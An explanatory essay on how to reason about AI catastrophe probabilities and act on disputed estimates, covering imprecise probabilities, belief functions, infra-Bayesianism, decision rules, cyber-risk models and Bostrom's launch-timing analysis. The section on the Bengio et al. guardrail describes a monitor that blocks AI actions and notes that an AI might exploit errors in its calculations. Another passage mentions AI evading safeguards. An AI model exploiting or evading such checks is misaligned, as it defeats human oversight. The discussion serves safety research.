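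An error bar around a best guess differs from a set of probabilities because it comes from a single distribution, which the analyst can average over to get one number. The insurer who couldn't tell houses with a 1% fire risk from houses with a 49% risk could still average the two to 25%. Someone whose set of probabilities runs from 1% to 49% doesn't favour 25% over 3%, so they have no single number to give. The same distinction applies to dates. "An 80% chance of AGI between 2030 and 2070, with a median of 2042" is a precise forecast with a wide error bar. In an imprecise forecast, the median is itself a range, such as 2038 to 2050.

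### What a range costs

The analyst still has to choose the limits of the set, and the evidence did not determine her choice of 10% and 90%. The table shows her range for the risk of catastrophe under three choices of limits.

| Likelihood ratio for the high-risk model | Weights from 10% to 90% | Weights from 1% to 99% | Every weight between 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 6% to 45% | 1.5% to 49.5% | 1% to 50% |
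| 81 | 45% to 49.9% | 23% to 50% | 1% to 50% |
| 1/81 | 1.1% to 6% | 1% to 28% | 1% to 50% |

The last column never changes because it includes all prior odds except zero and infinity, and multiplying all of those by 81 gives the same set. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses it as a problem for people who want their set to contain every prior compatible with the evidence, which is nearly every prior when there is little evidence. The analyst can avoid inertia by discarding extreme priors, but she needs a reason to discard them. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which discarding priors seems to conflict with the principle that led many people to use a set, that beliefs should reflect only the evidence.

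Learning something can also widen the range, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose an analyst knows that 10% of AI systems of a certain kind have a hidden flaw. A test for the flaw is equally accurate on flawed and sound systems, but she doesn't know how accurate it is. It might be right 90% of the time, or only 30% of the time if it reacts to a harmless trait that is more common in sound systems.

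| | Chance of a flaw, accuracy from 30% to 90% | Chance of a flaw, accuracy of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% |
| After an alarm | 4.5% to 50% | 14% |
| After no alarm | 1.2% to 21% | 7% |

An exact 10% turns into a wide range whichever result she gets. She knows this in advance, so she seems to have a reason to refuse a free test, which critics find absurd. A precise Bayesian whose average estimate of the accuracy is 60% just moves to 14% or 7%. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't merely an artefact of using sets. In this example the wide range is also useful, because the analyst can see from it, as she couldn't from the 14%, that she should find out how accurate the test is before relying on it.

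### The case against always having a best guess

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how altruists should act under deep uncertainty, argued in a series of 2025 essays that people often shouldn't have a single best guess. Suppose a forecaster is choosing between 40 and 50 as a median. She can find reasons for each but no good way to weigh those reasons against each other. Choosing one number would be arbitrary, so DiGiovanni would have her keep the whole range from 40 to 50. He thinks some numbers can still be ruled out. For example, he trusts his sense that AI progress is too fast for 2060 to be a reasonable median date for AGI.

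DiGiovanni argues that there is no best guess hidden in the range that more thought would reveal. He reasons that a small improvement to one of two options should settle the choice for someone who considers them exactly equal, but makes no difference to someone who can't compare them. He imagines a person who has no idea whether research on controlling AI systems does more good or harm overall. If this person were told that the research might also slightly harm digital minds, they would still have no idea, rather than conclude that it is slightly harmful.

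How wide the range should be depends on how well people understand the process and how often they have predicted similar ones correctly. The chance that a sandwich will kill someone needs only a narrow range. DiGiovanni thinks the effects of advanced AI on the distant future need a very wide one. For example, early warnings about AGI looked clearly good, but they may have encouraged people to found companies to build it. He accepts that superforecasters have shown they can be quite precise about geopolitics, but he thinks this is because geopolitics depends on human behaviour that they know fairly well. The distant effects of AI may depend on mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

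The summary *Cluelessness* presents DiGiovanni's radical conclusion that an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring any action to any other, because the expected values of our actions are too imprecise to compare. People may still have other reasons to act, such as duties to those around them. This conclusion is much more contentious than the advice about 40 and 50, since it requires the ranges to be wide enough to overlap for every pair of actions. One critic also asks how anyone can tell where understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. Every other use of sets has the same difficulty. When DiGiovanni judges 2060 unreasonable, he sets the edge of his range by intuition, much as a precise forecaster sets a median.

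### The exchange with the *AI 2027* forecasters

DiGiovanni made his case to the *AI 2027* forecasters in a discussion of their model. One of them had defended the model by arguing that forecasting AGI is important, and that any forecast that includes all the major factors needs intuitive estimates of some quantities. The forecaster added that attempting a forecast and publishing it advances public understanding and makes the forecasters' reasoning easier to inspect, and concluded that models like theirs are worth publishing.

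DiGiovanni objected to what "making the attempt" meant. He argued that intuition can't justify one precise distribution, because forecasters get little feedback on events this unusual and well-informed people still disagree about them. The forecaster agreed that nobody can determine the quantities precisely but didn't think this mattered much, and said the model was valuable because it offered a fairly comprehensive framework and set out its authors' reasons. DiGiovanni then asked whether the authors accepted imprecise probabilities in principle and were publishing a precise distribution only as an illustration. If so, he thought a precise one could mislead readers and an imprecise forecast would be more transparent.

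With a ten-year target and no speed-up from AI research, the model gives a wait of 28 months if each doubling is 15% shorter than the last, 51 months if each is 5% shorter, and 73 months if doublings don't get shorter. A forecaster who can't rank these three assumptions would report a range of 28 to 73 months, while one who gives each a precise weight would report a distribution with one median.

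Whether the forecaster reports a range or a median matters less to readers than whether she publishes the three waits. A reader who has them can ignore her weights and take the range, or use the weights to get the median. Someone who sees only the median can't tell how much it depends on a guess about shrinking doublings. DiGiovanni's complaint is therefore strongest against headline medians, and a good table of alternative assumptions answers much of it.

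### Replies from precise Bayesians

DiGiovanni's critics reply that probabilities are supposed to represent what a person knows, and that a prior does this even when evidence is missing. One critic used the example of a coin with an unknown bias. No fixed chance of heads describes someone's ignorance of the bias, but a distribution over the possible biases does, and that distribution is still one precise prior. DiGiovanni responded by asking for the critic's prior that, in a thousand years, a superintelligence from Earth will have values close to those of people today, and why that number and no other would represent what the critic knows. The critic didn't offer a number and concluded that they disagreed about who had the burden of proof.

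A more practical reply is that people have to act anyway. Another critic argued that refusing to act unless the action looks better under every probability in the set would lead to worse results than following a best estimate. He said an honest range for most questions would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which would leave anyone following this rule unable to act. DiGiovanni said this wasn't his rule. He doesn't treat inaction as a default, and he considers both options permissible when neither looks better under every probability in the set.

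A permissive rule for choosing from a range can let someone turn down a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes the statistician Peter Walley's view that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence, and argues against it with two bets on the same claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. Bet A has a positive expected value at any probability below 60%, and bet B at any probability above 40%, so a Bayesian with a single probability always wants at least one of them. For someone whose range is 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A is between −$5 and $12.50, and that of bet B is between −$7.50 and $10. If her rule lets her decline any bet with a negative expected value somewhere in her range, she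 may decline both and give up a sure $5.

Ranges are also harder to score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) says that scoring rules have to be adapted to account for every distribution in the set. The obvious adaptations of the Brier score don't work well. Suppose a forecaster reports 1% to 20% and the event doesn't happen. Her score is 0.0001 if the scorer uses the best probability in her range and 0.04 if he uses the worst. If forecasters know he will use the best, they should always report 0% to 100%, which guarantees a perfect score. If they know he will use the worst, widening a range can never help, so they have no reason to admit imprecision. Scoring the midpoint treats 1% to 20% the same as 10.5%. This is a serious drawback for AI milestones, because checking forecasts against outcomes is the best way to expose a poor forecaster. It matters much less for extinction,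 where nobody can usefully score a precise forecast either.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's alternative to P(doom) also uses two numbers, but they measure evidence. In his example, a die has one face with a star, two blank faces, and three hidden faces. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One face certainly has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome. Two faces are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a star a probability of 1/3.

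For an AI catastrophe, Lohn would ask an expert for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. He calculates probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out I. The table applies this to two invented experts whose probabilities match the opening medians of the 2023 study. Its last column instead calculates probability by splitting I evenly between the two outcomes.

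| | C | N | I | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 25% | 50% |

The two experts' probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because they have the same evidence for a catastrophe but different amounts of evidence against it. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility. The participants' stated reasons lead him to expect that the real groups also differed in their belief in catastrophe.

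The last column shows that the conversion depends on an assumption. If the experts divide their ignorance evenly, the gap shrinks from a factor of 250 to a factor of two. This supports Lohn's request that experts report the three numbers, because a single probability doesn't show how they handled their ignorance, and nobody can recover the three numbers from it alone.

An analyst combines two experts' estimates by multiplying them. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while the other assigns 20% and 80%. The product is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's number for catastrophe is multiplied by the other's for no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to sum to 1, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Under Yager's rule,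 the conflict counts as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 3% + 29% = 32%.

| What the experts mean by the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty, but the analyst considers each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
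| Certainty, but the analyst considers each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging. For the experts with 30% reliability, this method gives a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of 75%.

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule, when nobody admits ignorance, gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem with a prior of 50%. Both experts then appear to have evidence against catastrophe. Suppose instead that both started at 1% and independent evidence raised them to 15% and 20%. Each has strong evidence for catastrophe, and the combined odds are

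(0.15/0.85) × (0.20/0.80) × 99 ≈ 4.4

which is a probability of about 81%. A method meant to avoid arbitrary priors can therefore smuggle one in, and it changes the answer by a factor of 19.

Lohn concedes that the combination rules give different answers, that none is always best, and that some cases produce paradoxes. Asking for belief and plausibility still means trying to quantify the unknowable, and analysts have less practice with it than with probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication. He cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the approach, in warning that belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability. The 4.2% illustrates this, since it would put the probability below both experts' figures. But Lohn also quotes Pearl's concession that belief functions offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The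 three-number report therefore seems more useful than the rules for combining such reports.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Belief and plausibility describe what an expert knows about listed outcomes. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for a harder problem, in which the world is too complicated for any of an agent's models to be true. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, so one wrong part makes it false. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, which can constrain part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "when the safeguard is on, accidents happen on at most 1% of days" includes every distribution that respects this limit, whatever it implies about the weather or the economy. Some of the hypotheses in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) predict only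 that a certain average will be at least some minimum value if the agent takes one recommended action.

The agent chooses the action whose worst case within the set is best. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates this with a well-known puzzle about two urns. Half the balls in one are red, and nobody knows the mixture in the other. By symmetry, a Bayesian gives red a 50% chance in both, but many people prefer to bet on the known urn. If an agent's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn ranges from 30% to 70%, it values a ticket that pays $100 on red at $30 for that urn and $50 for the known one.

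The agent also has to learn which set of distributions is right. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures the agent's success against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight. Infra-Bayesianism also adds an offset to each distribution in a set, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. The offset tracks value in situations that the agent's observations have ruled out, which keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

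This is a theory of how agents should learn and act, and turning it into a forecasting method would take several more steps. Somebody would have to write partial hypotheses about AI, choose a prior over them, and find a way to score the resulting ranges. Forecasters would also need many outcomes to learn from, since the agents' guarantees apply to long series of choices. Even then, a true hypothesis might not help answer the question. For example, the best systems' time horizon was at least 16 hours in March 2026. If it doubles at least once a year after that, it will be at least 256 hours in March 2030. But this hypothesis doesn't constrain the chance of catastrophe, so the range for that is 0% to 100%. To get a narrower range, a forecaster has to assume more, which makes the hypothesis harder to get right.

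### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses worst-case reasoning for a more limited purpose: deciding whether to block an action that an AI system proposes. The paper describes a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm could understate the risk, so the committee uses the highest estimate, which can't be below the true chance of harm.

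Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method leaves out the least plausible ones. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose four theories have posteriors of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and they give an action a 1%, 5%, 30% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively. The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 4%, while the limit depends on α.

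| α | Theories kept | Highest chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Two | 5% |
| 0.03 | Three | 30% |
| 0.004 | Four | 90% |

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always remains in the set. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05, so if the true theory's prior is 10%, α must be below 0.005. The limit in the example is then 90%, and the system would probably block the action. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so the user has to guess how small α should be.

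One test of the method used a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever's reward depended on ten hidden yes-or-no features, which made 1,024 possible theories, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked a lever and explosions were frequent. It blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Since each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee would need an α below 0.00005, far toward the cautious end of the range.

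The same caution would make the method nearly useless for estimating P(doom). The calm forecaster gives the high-risk model a weight of 10%, so any α up to 0.1 would keep that model and set the limit at 50%. The limit would stay at 50% for decades if the only new evidence were years without a catastrophe. That limit is a poor summary of what the forecaster expects, though it may be a good reason to block one action when the system can choose another.

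The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior. If it is missing, the posterior may concentrate on the closest available theory, which could underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that using theories that describe only part of the world might eventually remove this requirement, much as infra-Bayesianism tries to do. They also leave open other problems, including how to calculate the posteriors for realistic theories and how to stop an AI system from exploiting errors in the calculation. In 2025, Bengio and several of his co-authors included this kind of guardrail in a larger proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would maintain many theories and use them to estimate whether another AI system's actions are dangerous, so its protection would still depend on at least one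 of those theories anticipating the danger.

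## When the choice of prior or model changes the decision

A guardrail on an AI system can be very cautious about one action because the system can usually choose another. But a government considering a safety measure has to weigh the measure's cost against the risk it removes. It needs to know whether the probability of harm is high enough to justify the cost, though it doesn't always need a precise estimate.

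If a measure costs $1 billion and removes 20% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, it saves 0.2 × p × $1 trillion on average, where p is the probability of the catastrophe. This exceeds the measure's cost when p is above 0.5%. The average saving is $0.2 billion at the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% and $50 billion at the concerned group's 25%, so only the concerned group should support the measure. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion instead, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and both groups should support the measure even though their estimates differ by a factor of 250.

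A disputed prior or model therefore matters to a decision when defensible estimates fall on both sides of the probability at which the best action changes. That probability is

threshold = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

An analyst can calculate the threshold before anyone debates P(doom), though its inputs may also be disputed. For example, if the measure removes only 2% of the risk, the threshold in the first case rises from 0.5% to 5%.

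### Three ways to choose

When the estimates support different decisions, a decision-maker can still weight them and maximise expected value. In the first case, she should buy the measure if she gives more than 1.6% of the weight to the 25% estimate and the rest to the 0.1% estimate. Someone who mostly agrees with the sceptics should therefore buy it unless she is almost certain they are right. The evidence may not justify any particular weights, but here only extreme weights would change the decision.

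She could instead choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss, which requires no weights. At the 25% estimate, the expected loss is 250 without the measure and 201 with it, so she buys it. But under this rule, the 0.1% estimate has no effect, and she would buy the same measure even at a price of almost 50. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine climate and economics, says the rule is often too conservative.

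An action's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best action for the true risk. Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest regret across both estimates is smallest.

| | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | Regret if the risk is 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the measure | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Don't buy it | 0 | 49 | 49 |

Buying wins easily at a cost of 1. The rules differ more as the price rises.

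| Rule | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Expected value, with a weight of 5% on the 25% estimate | 2.7 |
| Minimax regret | 25.1 |
| Best worst case | 50 |

With two estimates and a yes-or-no choice, minimax regret gives the same answer as weighting the estimates equally, so it doesn't avoid the choice of weights. Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change what it recommends. At a price of 30, the largest regret is 29.8 for buying the measure and 20 for doing nothing, so the rule rejects the measure. Suppose a stronger measure, which costs 60 and removes 40% of the risk, is also available. The rule rejects it because its largest regret is 59.6. But adding it raises the largest regret of doing nothing to 40, which is more than the original measure's 29.8, so the rule now recommends the original measure.

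All of these calculations assume that the measure does no harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists harms that are hard to count, such as rules that favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct defensive uses of AI or discourage research that nobody will know was possible. Suppose the measure might, in the worst case, add six percentage points to the chance of another disaster costing 1,000. Buying it at a price of 1 could then bring a regret of 60.8, compared with 49 for doing nothing, and both minimax regret and the worst-case rule reject it. A decision-maker maximising expected value would still buy it if she gave the 25% estimate a weight of 5% and the harm a chance of 2%. Cautious rules therefore favour whichever side has described the worse disaster, so leaving out the measure's harms decides the result in advance.

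### Waiting, testing and changing course

The decision-maker may not have to decide today. Suppose the measure costs 10 and she gives the 25% estimate a weight of 10%. Buying now saves 5.2 on average, less than the measure costs, so she shouldn't commit. If a study will reveal the right estimate within a year, she has better options.

| Plan | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Commit now | −4.8 |
| Wait a year, with the measure still fully effective | 4.0 |
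| Wait a year, with the measure only half as effective | 1.5 |
| Start now at 2 a year for five years, and cancel after a year if the risk is 0.1% | 2.2 |

Waiting is best if it costs nothing. If delay halves the measure's effect, starting now is better, provided she can cancel. (The last row ignores the tiny benefit of a year's protection when the risk is low.)

The study also has to be informative enough to change her decision. To justify a cost of 10, she would need to raise her weight on the 25% estimate from 10% to about 20%, which takes a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Evidence with a ratio of 1.2 would leave her decision the same whether it raised or lowered that weight, so she shouldn't pay for it or wait for it. Where rival accounts of AI risk predict nearly the same observations until shortly before a catastrophe, she would learn little by waiting.

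RAND's review recommends contingency plans with concrete triggers for reconsidering them, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects by itself or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are useful only if they can be measured. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, so the software trigger won't be reliable until longer tests are built.

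### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Analysts have much more evidence about AI-assisted cyberattacks than about loss of control. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attempt. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30%, expected damage nearly triples.

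To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they split it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assume the attacker must complete every step. This is a chain like Carlsmith's, but its starting values come from case studies, police and government reports, and security companies' data on attacks that used little or no AI.

The estimated effect of AI comes from expert judgement tied to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Experts estimated each factor assuming that attackers have an AI system able to solve a given benchmark task. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part, covering only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert made 50 estimates, with a discussion and a second round. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude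 Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts.

They then simulated each model many times, taking all the values in each run from one expert so that an expert's optimistic or pessimistic answers stayed together. Bates's simulation of AI risk drew the value for every step from a different respondent, which lost the connection between one person's answers.

With the best benchmark results of October 2025, estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large businesses. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages. Part of the decrease may therefore come from how a language model expresses uncertainty.

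In nearly every scenario, the spread of estimates grew with the assumed ability of the AI. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so better data on one factor, such as the number of attackers, would still leave the total uncertain. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the human experts' average was higher than at least three-quarters of their simulated results, so a decision based on the average depends heavily on a minority of very high values. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the humans' estimates of the increase in total damage were more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

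Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose connecting such evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. New incidents and test results then update the estimate. They already had incidents to draw on, including one in early 2025 in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had left 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign to AI. They use phishing as a worked example and offer a way to set thresholds, but do not propose one definitive number.

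The cyber data have gaps, since victims often hide attacks and attackers rarely publish their failures, but there are enough attacks to reveal a badly wrong estimate within a few years. Loss of control has no yearly count to start from. An incident in which an AI system evades its safeguards may inform an early step in a model, but it doesn't show how often such incidents would lead to permanent disempowerment. Jackson and colleagues say in their workshop report that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for choosing safeguards or setting limits. A regulator might therefore reasonably rely on expected damage for ransomware and a more cautious rule for loss of control.

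### Policies that do tolerably under many models

In robust decision making, analysts test a candidate policy under many models, identify the assumptions under which it fails, revise it and try again. They want a policy that does tolerably well across the models, even if it isn't the best policy under any one of them.

In an invented example, three models put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 25%, and the catastrophe would cost 1,000. A modest policy costs 1 and removes 20% of the risk. A strict policy costs 60 and removes 80%. An adaptive policy costs 3 for monitoring and adopts the strict policy after a warning, which has a probability of 2%, 30% and 80% under the three models, respectively. The table shows each policy's expected total cost, including losses from catastrophe.

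| Policy | Risk 0.1% | Risk 5% | Risk 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50 | 250 | 140 |
| Modest | 1.8 | 41 | 201 | 91 |
| Strict | 60.2 | 70 | 110 | 59 |
| Adaptive | 5.2 | 59 | 141 | 31 |

The adaptive policy isn't the best under any model, but its largest regret across the models is smaller than any other policy's. If the chance of a warning under the 25% model is below about 60%, or the warning comes too late to act on, the strict policy's largest regret is smaller. The dispute has moved from P(doom) to whether warning signs would appear in time, and experiments and incidents can provide at least some evidence about that.

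Climate researchers have applied related methods at full scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 model structures from published work and finds the best policy under each, averaging over uncertain parameter values. It then tests the 100 policies across a range of possible futures and ranks them by their largest regret. Allowing for uncertainty about model structure favoured faster cuts in emissions.

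For AI, the approach is mostly still a recommendation, and worked applications are hard to find. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use robust decision making to choose which emergency capabilities to fund, since preparing for a broad set of scenarios will require more capabilities than they can afford. It favours capabilities that are useful in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones, and it suggests reviewing the choices whenever agreed warning signs appear. RAND's review favours investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. It also warns that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a sufficiently bad outcome.

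Like model averaging, robust decision making covers only the models that analysts include, so a policy that does well under 100 models may still fail under one they left out.

### Planning for early and late dates

Disputes about when advanced AI will arrive raise the same problem. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should plan for a broad range of dates instead of siding with short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon, estimates a 28% chance that AI will first match top experts at nearly every cognitive task in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of his probability.

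Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which is roughly how long it takes to plan and publish a book and have it widely read. The risk of early arrival therefore reduces the expected value of a book project by about 20%. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects such as building new research fields and organisations.

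One critic accepted the broad range but thought most of these people should still focus on early dates. He put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued that work aimed at early arrival has more influence, because fewer people are doing it and the danger is greater, and that it usually remains useful if AI comes later. Another reader doubted Ord's claim that the field already prepares enough for early arrival, because much of its research would take years to have an effect.

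This disagreement also has a threshold. Suppose a book is worth 2 if AI takes more than five years and nothing otherwise, while a quick project is worth 3 if AI comes within five years and 0.5 if it comes later. The book is better when the chance of early arrival is below one in three. With Ord's 20%, the book is worth 1.6 and the quick project 1.0. With a 50% chance, the book is worth 1.0 and the quick project 1.75. The critic's point about influence could raise the quick project's early value from 3 to 6, which would lower the threshold to one in five and make the two options equal at Ord's 20%. Someone who puts that value above 6 can accept all of Ord's probabilities and still reject his advice about the book.

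### From 1% to 99%

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates when to launch a superintelligent AI for a wide range of catastrophe probabilities, without choosing between them. He counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes they have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if a successful launch cut their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives a longer expected life when the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

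People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. The table gives the best delay in his basic model.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 1% risk now | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
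| 50% | Launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%, whatever it was at the start. Waiting another year at that point would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel.

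By the same formula, the sceptics' 0.1% implies launching now and the concerned group's 25% implies waiting about 2.8 years. That is a small difference for such a large disagreement about risk, but it depends on whose interests count. If the aim is the survival of humanity over many generations, ordinary deaths during the wait matter much less than the chance of extinction. If the formula replaces those deaths with an assumed 0.1% yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen below 1%, which takes about 31 years starting from 25%. The sceptics would still launch now, so the choice of prior matters far more under these values.

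Bostrom says that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Another reader objected that Bostrom never estimates the chance of anti-ageing medicine arriving without superintelligence, although he concedes that such medicine could justify a much longer delay. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety never improves and the risk is 50%, discounting future years by 3% a year also changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

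In a later version, the risk is unknown and people can learn about it from safety tests. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives equal prior weight to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. The choice of values sets the average risk at 50%, even though the weights are equal. Without the two highest values, the average would be 31%. The paper therefore assumes a P(doom) here, though it otherwise avoids choosing one.

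### What institutions do without an agreed number

Regulators often require a risk estimate without specifying how to make it. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model and estimate large-scale risks. The code doesn't define that term, and experts have no agreed standard. Two companies could therefore assess similar systems using differently structured risk models and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable. A regulator could check for this by asking each company which reasonable changes to its assumptions would reverse its decision.

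AI companies also use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a system can do something dangerous. The paper on cyber thresholds quotes OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability, which a system meets if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A system also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

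A company could restrict a system whenever it can't rule out that the system has reached this level. It then wouldn't need to decide whether the chance of a Critical capability is 5% or 40%. This makes sense when the restriction's downsides are small compared with the possible harm, testing can soon provide better evidence, and the company can lift the restriction later. If any of these conditions fails, the size of the probability matters again.

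Someone also has to decide what counts as ruling out a capability. If a system fails 20 independent attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, the usual 95% upper confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all failures. Even then, the testers may have missed the instructions or tools that would make the attack work. A company can't run comparable tests for extinction, and a rule against anything that might conceivably cause it would forbid almost every advanced system.
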